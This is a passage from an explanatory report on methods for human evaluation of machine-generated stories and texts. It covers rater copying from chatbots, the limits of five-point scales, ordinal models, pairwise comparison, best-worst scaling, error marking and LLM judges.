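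*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers often left out what the raters earned, so teams can't easily learn from one another's choices about pay. This omission was more common in evaluations of models than in papers that built datasets.

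### Raters who use a language model

A rater can also save time by pasting each story into a chatbot and copying its score. The available rates of language model use are for written answers, so they are only a rough guide to how many raters do this. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 30 to 40% of crowd workers relied on language models to produce text, and a 2025 finding by Zhang, Xu and Alvero that 34% of participants on Prolific said they used language models for open-ended questions.

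The newer evidence is a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, in which 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing said they had seen language-model use in their data. The figure of 44 counts researchers who had noticed any such use, so it doesn't measure how many workers use language models. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

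The most common warning signs were a machine-like writing style and unusually fast answers, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Neither sign helps much in detecting AI-generated scores, because a score from 1 to 5 contains no writing and a rater can wait before submitting it. Attention checks may not help either, since a model can pass standard quality checks. Some researchers warn participants not to use AI, but Velutharambath and colleagues point out that this may give them the idea.

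Copied scores are especially damaging when researchers use the ratings to check an LLM judge. Suppose one of three raters copies every score from the model that serves as the judge, and the judge's scores are uncorrelated with the average of the two raters who actually read the outputs but have the same variance. The judge's correlation with the three-person average would still be about 0.45, so a useless judge would look moderately good.

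Researchers can ask raters to explain their scores, because written explanations can show signs of copying that scores alone don't, but a model can write the explanations too. Supervising a randomly chosen part of the panel, as the interface study did with its raters, is a more dependable check. If the remote raters' scores are much closer to a language model's than the supervised raters' scores are, some remote raters have probably been copying.

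## What a five-point scale records and what its average hides

When a rater gives one story a 4 and another a 3, the scores show which story the rater thinks is better, but not by how much. This is true even if the rater is well trained, rested and honest. Researchers usually average such scores anyway, which treats every step on the scale as the same size.

### Ordered categories and equal steps

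A score from 1 to 5 is ordinal, meaning it places a text in one of five ordered categories. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, point out that researchers could relabel these categories A to E, or 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, and lose no information. The steps between ratings may differ in size, unlike those on an interval scale such as temperature in degrees Celsius, where every step is the same. For example, a rater may move easily from a 3 to a 4 but save the 5 for something exceptional.

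The size of the steps can decide which text comes out ahead. Suppose three raters score two texts:

| Text | Scores | Average with equal steps | Average if the points are worth 1, 3, 4, 4.2 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4 | 3.00 | 3.13 |
| B | 3, 3, 2 | 2.67 | 3.67 |

The uneven values describe raters who consider a 1 a disaster and see little difference between a 3 and a 4. From lowest to highest, A's scores are 1, 4 and 4, and B's are 2, 3 and 3. A is one step below B on the lowest score and one step above on each of the other two, so B ranks higher whenever the step from 1 to 2 is more than twice the step from 3 to 4.

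An average also hides disagreement. A story that half the judges rate 1 and half rate 5 averages 3, and so does a story that every judge rates 3. A magazine editor might well treat the two differently, because only the first has devoted fans.

### Four ways raters use the points differently

A rater who spaces the scale differently from another scores lower on only part of it, whereas a strict rater scores every story lower. A table of two raters' scores for the same stories can show this difference. For example, Ben may give a 3 to every story that Ana scores 3 or 4, but agree with her about the rest.

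In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), 15 people scored model answers from 1 to 5 after half an hour of training with a detailed scoring guide. Pairs of raters gave the same score 52.2% of the time and differed by at least two points 17.1% of the time. Raters mostly agreed on which answers were poor but differed over the good ones. They may have agreed on what deserves a 1 but not on what deserves a 5, or they may have valued different things in a good answer.

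Written reasons can help separate these explanations, because two raters who describe the same faults but give different scores are probably using the points differently. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave each rater's score and written reasons to a language model, which produced a new score from a fixed scoring guide. The new scores were closer to the scores people gave using the same guide. The task was answering questions from documents, and it is easier to write a rule for how many points to deduct for a missing fact than for a dull ending.

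Some raters hardly ever give a 1 or a 5, and others give little else, so the spread of scores for the same texts differs between raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) shows how large this difference can be between people and an LLM judge, Gemini Flash, on the SummEval collection of summaries. The table gives the percentage of summaries that received each score.

| Criterion and rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
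|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, people | 5 | 14 | 36 | 20 | 25 |
| Coherence, Gemini | 4 | 39 | 52 | 5 | 0 |
| Fluency, people | 0 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 88 |
| Fluency, Gemini | 0 | 18 | 54 | 27 | 1 |
| Fluency, Gemini after four examples | 0 | 1 | 7 | 24 | 68 |

For coherence, people gave a 1 or a 5 to 30% of the summaries, while Gemini did so for 4%. Adding four examples to the prompt raised Gemini's share of 5s for fluency from 1% to 68%, so its earlier scores partly reflected a different use of the scale.

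The middle score, 3, can mean "average" or "I can't tell". In *Extensible Prompts for Language Models on Zero-shot Language Style Customization* (2022), raters scored texts 0, 0.5 or 1 on three criteria. For relevance, 0.5 meant "somewhat relevant", but for style it meant the rater was unsure. The UCLA students' instructions in 2023 also allowed a middle score for uncertainty. Raters tend to give uncertain 3s to confusing texts, and they are likely to change those scores if they rate the same text again. A separate "can't judge" box would keep uncertain 3s out of the average.

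When most texts are good, a five-point scale leaves raters too little room at the top to distinguish between them. In SummEval, people gave 88% of the summaries a 5 for fluency and 89% a 5 for consistency with the source, so these scores could hardly separate one good system from another. The signs of this problem are many 5s, system averages within a few tenths of each other and, often, an alpha near zero even though raters give the same score most of the time.

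A scale with more points doesn't necessarily help. In *Preserving What Matters* (2026), an LLM judge scored summaries from 1 to 10 for freedom from invented content, and every model averaged at least 9.97 on three public benchmarks. Harder tasks can leave more room below a perfect score. In *North Small Translate* (2026), people marked one strong system's errors on two sets of translation tests. The paper found the 2024 set nearly solved for widely used languages but the 2026 set much harder. The two rounds used somewhat different raters, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

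Identical scores can also result from a flaw in the judge. According to *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), an LLM judge gave every machine-written story the same score on some aspects of creativity, while the scores people gave varied.

### The argument that averages misstate preferences

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, argue that average scores can identify the wrong system as better even if every rater is sincere. They treat a rater's score for a story as an estimate of its utility to that rater, utility being the economic term for the benefit a person gets from an outcome. A writing system is then like a lottery whose prizes are stories, and its average score estimates the lottery's expected utility.

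Von Neumann and Morgenstern set out the conditions a person's preferences must meet for expected utility to match them. Given any two systems, the person must prefer one or be indifferent between them, and the preferences must not be circular. If one system is best, another worst and a third in between, some mixture of the best and worst must be as good as the third. Mixing the same extra system into two others in equal proportion must not change which of the two the person prefers.

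Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think that people often break the last condition. Suppose a company prefers chatbot X to chatbot Y, and neither ever writes anything offensive. If both start giving offensive replies at the same low rate, the company may find both unusable and stop caring which is better, even though X's average would still be higher.

Averaging scores from several people also requires that they agree on the best and worst possible texts and give these the same top and bottom scores. Otherwise, raters who use the whole scale have more influence. Suppose one rater gives X a 5 and Y a 1, while two others give X a 3 and Y a 4. X averages 3.67 and Y 3.00, although two of the three raters prefer Y. The first rater may care more about the difference or may just use a wider range, and we can't tell which from the scores. In translation, researchers can fix the ends of the scale by showing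 raters a correct and an incorrect version, but they can't do this for stories because nobody can supply the best possible one.

Rounding can reverse a preference even when the steps are equal. In Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proof, raters have an exact quality in mind, from 0 to 5, and round it up to a whole number. Suppose all of system X's stories are worth 2.9, so each gets a 3. Half of system Y's stories are worth 2.1 and get a 3, and the other half are worth 3.1 and get a 4. X's stories are better on average, by 2.9 to 2.6, but Y has the higher average score, by 3.5 to 3.0. This can happen only if the true gap is smaller than the difference between the average amounts that rounding adds to the two systems' scores, which is never more than one point.

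This objection seems weaker in practice than the one about raters' ranges. When each system's stories vary in quality by several points, rounding up adds about half a point to every average, which mostly cancels out when comparing systems. Rounding could still matter when the systems are close and their stories are all of similar quality.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose asking raters about the systems directly, a method they call system-level probabilistic assessment. Each rater reads several texts from both systems, written for the same prompts, and then estimates from 0 to 100% how likely it is that one system is the better writer. Researchers average the estimates and test whether the result differs from 50%. They can also ask how likely it is that the other system is better, and drop any rater whose two answers add up to more than 110%. The method assumes that people's estimates are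 right on average. Each rater must also decide how much a terrible story should count against a system that usually writes well.

To test it, 90 crowd workers judged stories by people and by four versions of GPT-3 (Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, from smallest to largest). Each worker read stories for five prompts, scored them from 1 to 5 and estimated the probabilities.

| First and second writer | Expected result | Estimated chance that the first is better | First writer's lead in average score |
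|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage, Ada | Babbage better | 68.8% | 0.64 |
| Curie, Babbage | Curie better | 63.0% | 0.32 (not significant) |
| Davinci, Curie | Davinci better | 57.5% | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Ada, people | People better | 42.0% | −0.82 |
| People, Davinci | No difference | 54.4% (not significant) | −0.39 |

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky found that the new method produced all five expected results and the averages only two, but they counted a result as significant at the 10% level. At the usual 5% level, the new method would lose its result for Ada and people, leaving it with four. The averages would no longer show a difference between people and Davinci, which would bring their count to three.

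The averages also put the four GPT-3 versions in the expected order, although two of the gaps were not significant. The expected tie between people and Davinci is doubtful too, because Clark and colleagues tested whether crowd workers could tell if a person or a machine wrote a text, not which text they preferred. The experiment therefore suggests that the new method detects small differences more easily, but it is weak evidence that averages reverse people's preferences.

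The method measures how sure people are that one system is better, but not how much better it is. It needs many different raters, and some may not understand probabilities. In a similar experiment with images, people were surprisingly confident after seeing a single example from each system, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend at least four.

### Ordinal models

Researchers can also keep the five-point scale and analyse its scores as ordered categories. An ordinal regression model assumes that four cutpoints divide a rater's continuous, unobserved impression of quality into the five scores.

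Syiem and Velloso explain the cutpoints with an example in which 10% of scores are 1s and 15% are 2s. The model assumes that impressions follow a standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Since 10% of this curve lies below −1.28, that is the cutpoint between a 1 and a 2. A total of 25% lies below −0.67, the cutpoint between a 2 and a 3. Now suppose another system is better by half a standard deviation. The whole curve moves up by 0.5 while the cutpoints stay in place, and the model predicts about 4% 1s and 8% 2s. In symbols, where Φ gives the share of the bell curve below a value:

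share of scores at or below k = Φ(cutpoint k − improvement)

The computer estimates the cutpoints and the improvement together from the scores. The cutpoints don't have to be evenly spaced, so the steps can be any size. A version called a cumulative link mixed model also allows for differences between raters and between texts.

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, tested how much it helps to analyse ratings with an ordinal model instead of a linear one, which treats the steps of the scale as equal. They fitted ordinal models to real ratings of generated text and used the results to simulate experiments in which one system was truly better than another. Each system had 50, 100 or 500 texts, and each text had three or ten ratings. They then analysed the simulated scores with both kinds of model.

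The ordinal model was always more likely to detect the difference, especially when the difference was small or the ratings were noisy. It did about as well with 50 texts as the linear model did with 100. At the rates in the Mechanical Turk experiments, getting three ratings for each of 50 extra stories would have cost $36 per system.

The saving may be smaller with real data. Howcroft and Rieser generated the scores from an ordinal model, so that model's assumptions were correct by design. They also simulated only systems that really differed, so their results can't show how often either method would report a difference between two equal systems. Their broader warning that many studies are too small depends less on how they simulated the scores. Even with the ordinal model, a study needed about 100 texts with three ratings each to have an 80% chance of detecting a typical difference, unless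 the ratings had little noise.

Few researchers use these models. Syiem and Velloso examined 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction and found only ten analyses that used cumulative link models. Of 527 other statistical tests, 319 relied on distances between scores. Almost half of these were tests that researchers often choose because they make fewer assumptions, but they still subtract or average scores before ranking the results.

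The same problem can enter an ordinal analysis. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) subtracts the rating of a therapist's answer from the rating of a language model's answer and fits an ordinal model to the differences. The subtraction treats a 5 against a 4 as the same improvement as a 2 against a 1, an assumption that ordinal models are meant to avoid.

### When averages put systems in the right order

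For many comparisons, the spacing of the points makes no difference. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) describes a check for survey answers that works equally well for ratings of stories. It compares the share of each system's scores at or above each point from 2 to 5. If one system's share is higher at some points and lower at none, its average will be higher however the points are spaced. Text A fails this check against text B because fewer of its scores are 2 or higher but more are 4 or higher.

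If neither model leads at every point on the scale, their ranking depends on how uneven the steps between points are. Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to place sliders showing how far apart the points felt on an 11-point life satisfaction scale. They measured unevenness from 0, for equal steps, to 1, for a single step that covers the whole range. The average was 0.17 among those who passed the checks, after adjustments for effort and for people who had meant to make the steps equal.

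The spacing of 1, 3, 4, 4.2 and 5 has an unevenness of 0.37, much more than average. But texts A and B would tie if the five points had values of about 1, 2.3, 3.3, 3.9 and 5, an unevenness of only 0.13. A's lead is therefore fragile, as expected with three scores per text.

Kaiser and Lepinteur also reanalysed 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. About 60% of these estimates could change direction under some spacing of the answers, but only about 25% could if the spacing were plausibly uneven. Almost none of the main findings that were significant at the 5% level could be reversed in this way. The relative sizes of effects were much less secure. If the same holds for stories, "model A beats model B" is a safer claim than "A's lead over B is twice B's lead over C". But none of these studies measured how people space points for story quality, and they may do it less evenly.

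Some direct evidence also comes from ratings of text. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), a study of captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers, found the same main effects in ratings from 1 to 7 whether it used linear or ordinal models. Few of those ratings fell near either end of the scale. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky report that, in an annual machine translation contest, rankings based on average scores from 0 to 100 correlated strongly with rankings based on comparisons.

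Averages are therefore a reasonable way to rank systems if the same raters score all of them, the scores don't cluster at one end of the scale, and the leading system passes the check at every point. The gap between averages must also be larger than chance would explain.

### Does a longer scale help?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students score 150 items three times, about a week apart, on scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items included toxic comments, news summaries and answers to open-ended questions. Six language models also scored the items.

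The published human reliabilities are all above 0.94, but they are for the average of the 12 students. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Working backwards gives the figures for one student:

| Scale | Average of 12 students | One student | Agreement between the students' and models' averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.957 | 0.65 | 0.853 |
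| 0 to 10 | 0.941 | 0.57 | 0.805 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.953 | 0.63 | 0.840 |

The difference arises because individual tastes and slips partly cancel in an average. Averaging three raters like these should give a reliability of about 0.85 on the 0-to-5 scale. That is too optimistic for open-ended text, because toxic and harmless comments are easy to tell apart, which raises the overall figure. For the general questions in MT-Bench, which include creative writing, the published figure of 0.899 implies a reliability of about 0.43 for one student and 0.69 for three.

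The same effect appears with a larger panel in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), in which 80 people rated recordings of language learners. Their average rating had a reliability of about 0.98, but one rater's fluency scores had a reliability of 0.37.

Li and colleagues recommend the 0-to-5 scale because people and models agreed most closely on it. However, raters could use fractions such as 3.7 on every scale, so the experiment changed the range of numbers but not how finely raters could score. Its results therefore don't show that five or six points are better than ten. The best scale also depended on the task, and for MT-Bench it was 0 to 10. The students' lower reliability on the 0-to-10 scale came mainly from the six men, whose reliability fell from 0.904 to 0.836 while the women's barely changed, and one or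 two people could have caused that drop.

Other evidence doesn't clearly favour longer scales either. Gehrmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Belz and Kow in which continuous and discrete scales gave similar results, although raters preferred the continuous ones. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that LLM judges' scores can shift when the scale changes, so researchers using these judges should at least keep the scale fixed.

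A pilot can show how many levels raters can tell apart. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), pilot raters found a five-point scale for similarity of style confusing, so the researchers used three points. They settled on a yes-or-no rating for whether a reply was reasonable, because raters struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another.

### What researchers can repair

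Describing each point on the scale, or illustrating it with a sample text, helps raters agree on how far apart the points are, but it doesn't make the steps equal. The change in Gemini's fluency scores after four examples suggests that sample texts can have a large effect, though perhaps a smaller one on people.

Asking several questions about each criterion is closer to what Likert intended. For engagement, a form might ask whether the rater wanted to keep reading, whether their attention wandered and whether they would read another story like it. Three five-point answers, with the second reverse-scored, give 13 possible totals. Statisticians still disagree about whether such totals have equal steps. The extra questions add little if the halo effect shapes all the answers, and they can't make up for having too few raters.

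An ordinal model is most useful when systems are close or scores cluster near one end of the scale. It requires no extra rating time, and researchers can report its results alongside the averages. However, it replaces the assumption of equal steps with one about the shape of the hidden impressions, and Kaiser and Lepinteur note that similar reversals are possible with ordinal models. It also can't recover differences that raters never recorded because nearly every text got a 5. Some researchers collect a second kind of judgment as a check. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), which compared advice from GPT-5, GPT-4o and Reddit users, people both scored and ranked the answers.

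Publishing the distribution of scores is the easiest way to show what the averages hide. With five counts per system and criterion, readers can see whether scores bunch at the top of the scale or raters are divided, recalculate the averages with different distances between the points, and check whether one system is ahead at every point. For HANNA, which has eleven sources of stories and six criteria, that would be 330 numbers. If researchers also release each rater's scores under an anonymous code, readers can see which raters avoided the ends of the scale and whether the ranking depends on those raters.

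## Comparisons, rankings and marked passages instead of scores

Many of the problems with five-point scores arise when a rater turns a judgment into a number. Researchers can avoid this step by asking raters to compare texts, rank them or mark the passages that work or fail. But these formats require extra reading or omit something a score would have recorded.

### Choosing the better of two texts

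In a pairwise comparison, a rater reads two texts written for the same prompt and says which is better on a given criterion. The researchers hide each text's source, randomise the order and may allow ties.

The first section's sum shows the advantage. A rater's choice between stories A and B depends on the difference between the scores that the rater would have given them, and severity lowers both scores equally:

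score of A − score of B = difference in quality + difference in taste + difference in error

Comparing two stories directly removes the effect of a rater's severity. The spacing of the scale points no longer matters either, because the rater doesn't have to say how much better one story is. Removing severity helps most when each rater sees only a few texts, since it already cancels in the averages if everyone scores every system. Differences in taste remain in both cases. In the first section's example, Ana would still choose story B and Ben would still choose story A.

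### From votes to scores

With two systems, researchers can simply report each one's share of the votes. With more, they often fit the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every system a single score. If system A has score a and system B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Here exp(a) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power a. It represents the system's strength, so a system with twice another's strength should win two out of three votes against it.

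Suppose raters cast 30 votes on each pair of three systems. A beats B by 20 to 10, B beats C by 20 to 10, and A beats C by 24 to 6. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so we can set C's strength at 1. B won twice as many votes as C head to head, so B's strength is 2, and A won twice as many as B, so A's strength is 4. The model then predicts that A should win 4 / (4 + 1) of its votes against C, or 24 out of 30, which matches the actual result. The scores are the natural logarithms of the strengths: 1.39 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C.

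Real votes rarely fit a set of scores exactly. If A had beaten C by only 21 to 9, no three scores would reproduce all the results. A computer would instead find the scores that make the observed votes most probable, which are 1.04 for A, 0.52 for B and 0 for C.

| Result | Votes | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 20 of 30 | 18.8 of 30 |
| B beats C | 20 of 30 | 18.8 of 30 |
| A beats C | 21 of 30 | 22.2 of 30 |

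Each prediction is slightly off, but the predicted win totals match the actual totals of 41 for A, 30 for B and 19 for C.

The basic model can't represent ties. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) compared mathematical proofs written by language models. They counted a tie as half a win for each side and added a term for any general preference for the text that comes first. The basic model also assumes that votes are independent, so it gives 90 votes from three raters the same weight as 90 votes from 90 people unless researchers allow for the difference. It can't give a finite score to a system that wins every vote.

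### What comparisons cost and leave out

A set of n texts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The 97 stories the UCLA students scored in 2024 would make 4,656 pairs, and a rater who judged them all would read each story 96 times. Researchers who want to compare systems only need to pair stories written for the same prompt, but HANNA's eleven sources would still give 55 pairs per prompt and require ten times as much reading as scoring each story once. With two systems, comparison adds no reading, because each story belongs to one pair.

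Researchers can also have only a sample of the pairs judged, since the Bradley-Terry model can place two texts on the same scale without a direct comparison if other comparisons link them. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) used scores for 935 political advertisements derived from 9,489 human-judged pairs, about 2% of all possible pairs. Even so, each advertisement appeared in about 20 pairs.

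A forced choice also records indifference as a preference, which may have contributed to the near-chance agreement on the 2026 story pairs. Offering a tie helps only if raters use it. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers tended to avoid the neutral answer, while experts chose it more often for pairs that were hard to separate.

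Pooled comparisons can form a cycle even when every rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three systems A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Each system wins three of its six votes, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score, although every rater had a clear favourite.

A comparison also doesn't record whether either text is good. Adding the same number to every Bradley-Terry score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a high score doesn't mean that a system writes well. *AVGen-Bench* (2026), a test of AI-generated video, used comparisons for speech quality but rated on-screen text as good, OK or poor. If two models had both produced gibberish, a comparison might have ended in a tie and hidden the failure. Including human writing among the texts, as in the side-by-side Mechanical Turk experiment,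 at least gives readers a known standard.

A text can also win on one criterion because it fails on another. Petrov and colleagues normally compared two proofs only if an automated check had passed both as correct. When they dropped this condition, the conciseness rating of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate model, fell by 375 points, while that of Step-3.5-Flash, which solved about a third of the problems, rose by 303. Wrong proofs are often short and simple. Similarly, a story that ignores a difficult prompt may easily win on coherence.

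### Ranking several texts at once

Best-worst scaling gets more information from each reading. A rater sees a small set of texts, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. These two answers settle five of the six possible pairs, all but the order of the two texts in the middle. Judging five separate pairs would mean reading ten texts instead of four. The score is simple to calculate:

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

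If a text appears in eight sets and ranks first in five and last in one, its score is (5 − 1)/8, or 0.5. Scores run from −1 to 1.

In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) measured the intensity of sentiment and found best-worst scaling significantly more reliable than a rating scale for the same total number of judgments. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) used 718 sets of four sentences to measure how intense praise was. Items this short fit easily on a screen, but four 450-word stories take about nine minutes to read at 200 words a minute, and the rater has to remember the first while judging the last. The advantage may therefore not carry over to fiction.

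Other methods still use numbers but score each text relative to another. In magnitude estimation, which *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) describes, raters choose their own scale and judge every item against one fixed reference text. A rater who gives the reference story 100 might give 200 to a story that seems twice as good. Another rater may give the same reference 10, so researchers must convert the scores to a common scale, for example by dividing each score by that rater's score for the reference.

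*RankME* (2018) combined a continuous scale with ranking and found the ratings significantly more consistent than those from traditional methods. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) describes a contest for systems that turn structured data into sentences. Crowd workers saw five systems' outputs for the same data and scored them together. The organisers collected 4,239 of these five-way judgments for naturalness and 2,979 for quality, and each judgment implies ten pairwise comparisons.

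The contest also shows that a ranking may reliably separate only a few systems. For each criterion, the organisers could sort the systems into only five groups that differed significantly. Naturalness and quality each had a clear winner, a different system in each case, but the groups just below contained 13 and 11 systems respectively. Workers judged the two criteria in separate tasks and didn't see the source data when judging naturalness, so that a factual mistake would not lower the naturalness score. Researchers could take the same precaution against the halo effect in story ratings.

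### When people use more than one format

*Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?* (Popp, Keck and colleagues, 2025) tests six methods on the same texts. Four models, all now obsolete, answered the question "Why are listening tests conducted?" using a short passage on a company's internal website. The researchers chose one good and one bad answer from each model and randomly assigned 20 people to four of the methods, five to each. They used the other two methods, written comments and interviews, alongside each of these four. The table gives each model's overall rank.

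| Method | GPT-4 | Llama-2-70B | Luminous Base | Mistral-7B | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from 1 to 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 26 minutes |
| Yes-or-no answers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 33 minutes |
| Pairwise comparison | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 61 minutes |
| Best-worst scaling | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 38 minutes |

Popp and colleagues write that Mistral came last under every method, but their best-worst scores put it second, mainly because raters found its bad answers less bad than those from Luminous and Llama. One of Luminous's bad answers consisted of the letters A to E, and one of Mistral's repeated the same phrase. On the five-point scale, the bad answers from all three models averaged between 1.4 and 1.6, so the differences between them had little effect. In best-worst scaling, raters had to choose the worst answer, and the totals for these answers ranged from −36 for Mistral to −54 for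 Luminous. The same models' good answers differed little, all scoring between 29 and 31.

GPT-4 came first for a similar reason. Under every method, at least one other model's good answer beat both of GPT-4's answers, but GPT-4's bad answer was still usable. A study that sampled only good answers might have ranked another model first.

Because each method had its own five raters, differences between raters may also explain some of the changes in rank, and Popp and colleagues say the groups were too small for meaningful comparisons between models. The times are more informative. Pairwise comparison took more than twice as long as scoring. Three of its five raters found it tedious or exhausting, and some began to skim. Best-worst scaling took 38 minutes but covered only two criteria, while the other methods covered ten. Popp and colleagues estimate that a full study of the eight texts would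 need 13 raters with scores, costing €69, and 187 with pairs, costing €2,297, but estimates based on five raters per method are too uncertain for planning a budget.

Gienapp and colleagues ran a larger test of agreement. They collected answers of about 250 words to search questions, half written by people and half by GPT-4o, all based on retrieved documents. Five crowd workers compared each of 1,352 pairs and said which answer was better in seven respects, such as being easier to follow or covering more of the topic. In a smaller trial, workers rated 47 single answers on four-point scales.

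| Judgments | Average Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Pairs, all workers | 0.19 |
| Pairs, after removing the least competent workers | 0.41 |
| Single answers, after the same correction | 0.21 |

After the correction, agreement was 0.41 for pairs and 0.21 for single answers, so these figures can be compared fairly. The correction dropped roughly the quarter of workers with the lowest statistical estimates of competence. Dropping them raises agreement in either format, because workers who often disagree with the others tend to get low estimates. The payments for the single-answer trial covered fewer than 20 questionnaires, so its 0.21 depends on few people. The result favours pairs, but the size of the advantage is uncertain, and pairs cost roughly twice as much per answer.

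Even when comparing pairs, the workers probably read too fast. Each questionnaire contained 30 answers, totaling about 7,500 words, and 105 questions, and the workers took 25 minutes on average. At 300 words a minute, reading the answers alone would have taken all of that time.

Careful readers also disagreed about some pairs. For about a fifth of the pairs, the workers reached no majority on most of the questions. Three of the researchers judged 30 of these, and their alpha was only 0.03. A better format can't make raters agree about which text is better if the two are equally good.

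Petrov and colleagues first asked people to rate aspects of a proof from 0 to 5, but dropped this because they struggled to write a suitable scoring guide and the scores were too noisy to support conclusions. Three of the researchers and one outside mathematician then compared proofs in pairs instead. Their agreement measure gives 100% for the same choice, 50% if only one rater has no preference, and 0% for opposite choices, so guessing would score about 50%.

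| Criterion | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Insightfulness | 85.1% |
| Computational ease | 84.8% |
| Elegance | 83.0% |
| Cognitive simplicity | 80.7% |
| Conciseness | 58.2% |

The 83% agreement on elegance is surprisingly high for something that sounds like a matter of taste, but it may partly reflect the researchers' discussions of the project. They agreed with one another 89.0% of the time and with the outside mathematician 72.7% of the time, although he judged only 22 pairs. Petrov and colleagues don't give agreement figures for the abandoned scale, so we can't tell how much the change of format helped.

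In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings both by scoring them and by comparing pairs. They agreed more when comparing pairs for at least 14 of the 15 combinations of painting category and criterion, and agreement improved most on the overall judgment. The paper suggests that comparison helps most where the scoring guide is vague. That would make it attractive for judging qualities such as engagement, although readers can't take in two stories at once the way viewers can with two paintings.

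Direct scores and comparisons often produce similar rankings. For the political advertisements, experts' direct scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the scores from crowd workers' comparisons. For survey answers about fear of immigration, the correlation was 0.77.

### LLM judges need separate tests

A rating method's advantage with human raters may not hold for LLM judges. When an LLM judge scored proofs from 0 to 10, it agreed with people's choices on computational ease 66.7% of the time, compared with 82.1% when it judged pairs. For cognitive simplicity, the figures were 66.1% and 85.3%.

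Licht and colleagues found that comparisons worked better than plain scores. Language models tend to repeat a few numbers when they score. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gave most of the political advertisements a 1 or an 8. But a model also assigns a probability to every number it could have given, so if it puts 60% on a 6 and 40% on a 7, researchers can record 6.4. These weighted scores worked as well as comparisons or better, and needed fewer calls to the model. With five examples in the prompt, Qwen-2.5-72B's weighted scores for the advertisements had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ranking, compared with 0.87 for its comparisons.

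LLM judges also contradict themselves. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested whether three models would choose answer A over B, B over C and then C over A. GPT-4o did so in 4.7% of tests, Llama 4 in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 in 15.3%. These rates don't measure how often human raters do the same. A judge can also be consistent but wrong. Gienapp and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices mostly agreed with one another when they changed its prompt, but hardly agreed with the human verdicts (alpha between 0.00 and 0.16).

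### Marking the passages

The mathematicians had low agreement on conciseness because the two proofs they compared were often wordy in different places, and each rater's choice depended on which places bothered that rater more. A vote for one proof doesn't record which passages a rater found wordy, but marks on the text would.

A rater marks faults by highlighting the words that are wrong, naming the kind of fault and saying how serious it is. Researchers can then add up penalties. If a serious fault gets 5 points and a minor one gets 1, a 900-word story with one serious fault (a dead character returns without explanation) and two minor ones (clumsy repetitions) gets 7 penalty points, or 7.8 per thousand words. Researchers choose the weights, and different weights could change the ranking, so they should publish the marks as well as the totals.

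Translation researchers use an established version called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). It suits translation because a second rater can check most marks against the original text. If two raters disagree, researchers can see whether one missed an error or both saw it but disagreed about its severity. They can also count the errors that remain, which they can't do from a comparison.

However, marking depends heavily on careful raters, because someone who skims will find few faults and make a text look better than it is. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) studied how to make repeated evaluations of this kind rank translation systems in the same order. Its raters were experts who knew the task well, and the paper warns that its advice may apply less to other raters. A team that uses crowd workers could plant a few obvious faults and count how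 many each worker finds.

In stories, marking passages works for contradictions, repetition, clichés and factual mistakes, which a rater can point to. Originality is harder to locate. A twist may consist of ordinary sentences that surprise only because of what came before, and whether a plot is fresh depends on other stories the rater has read. Raters also can't highlight something that is missing, so a story with no marked faults may still be dull.

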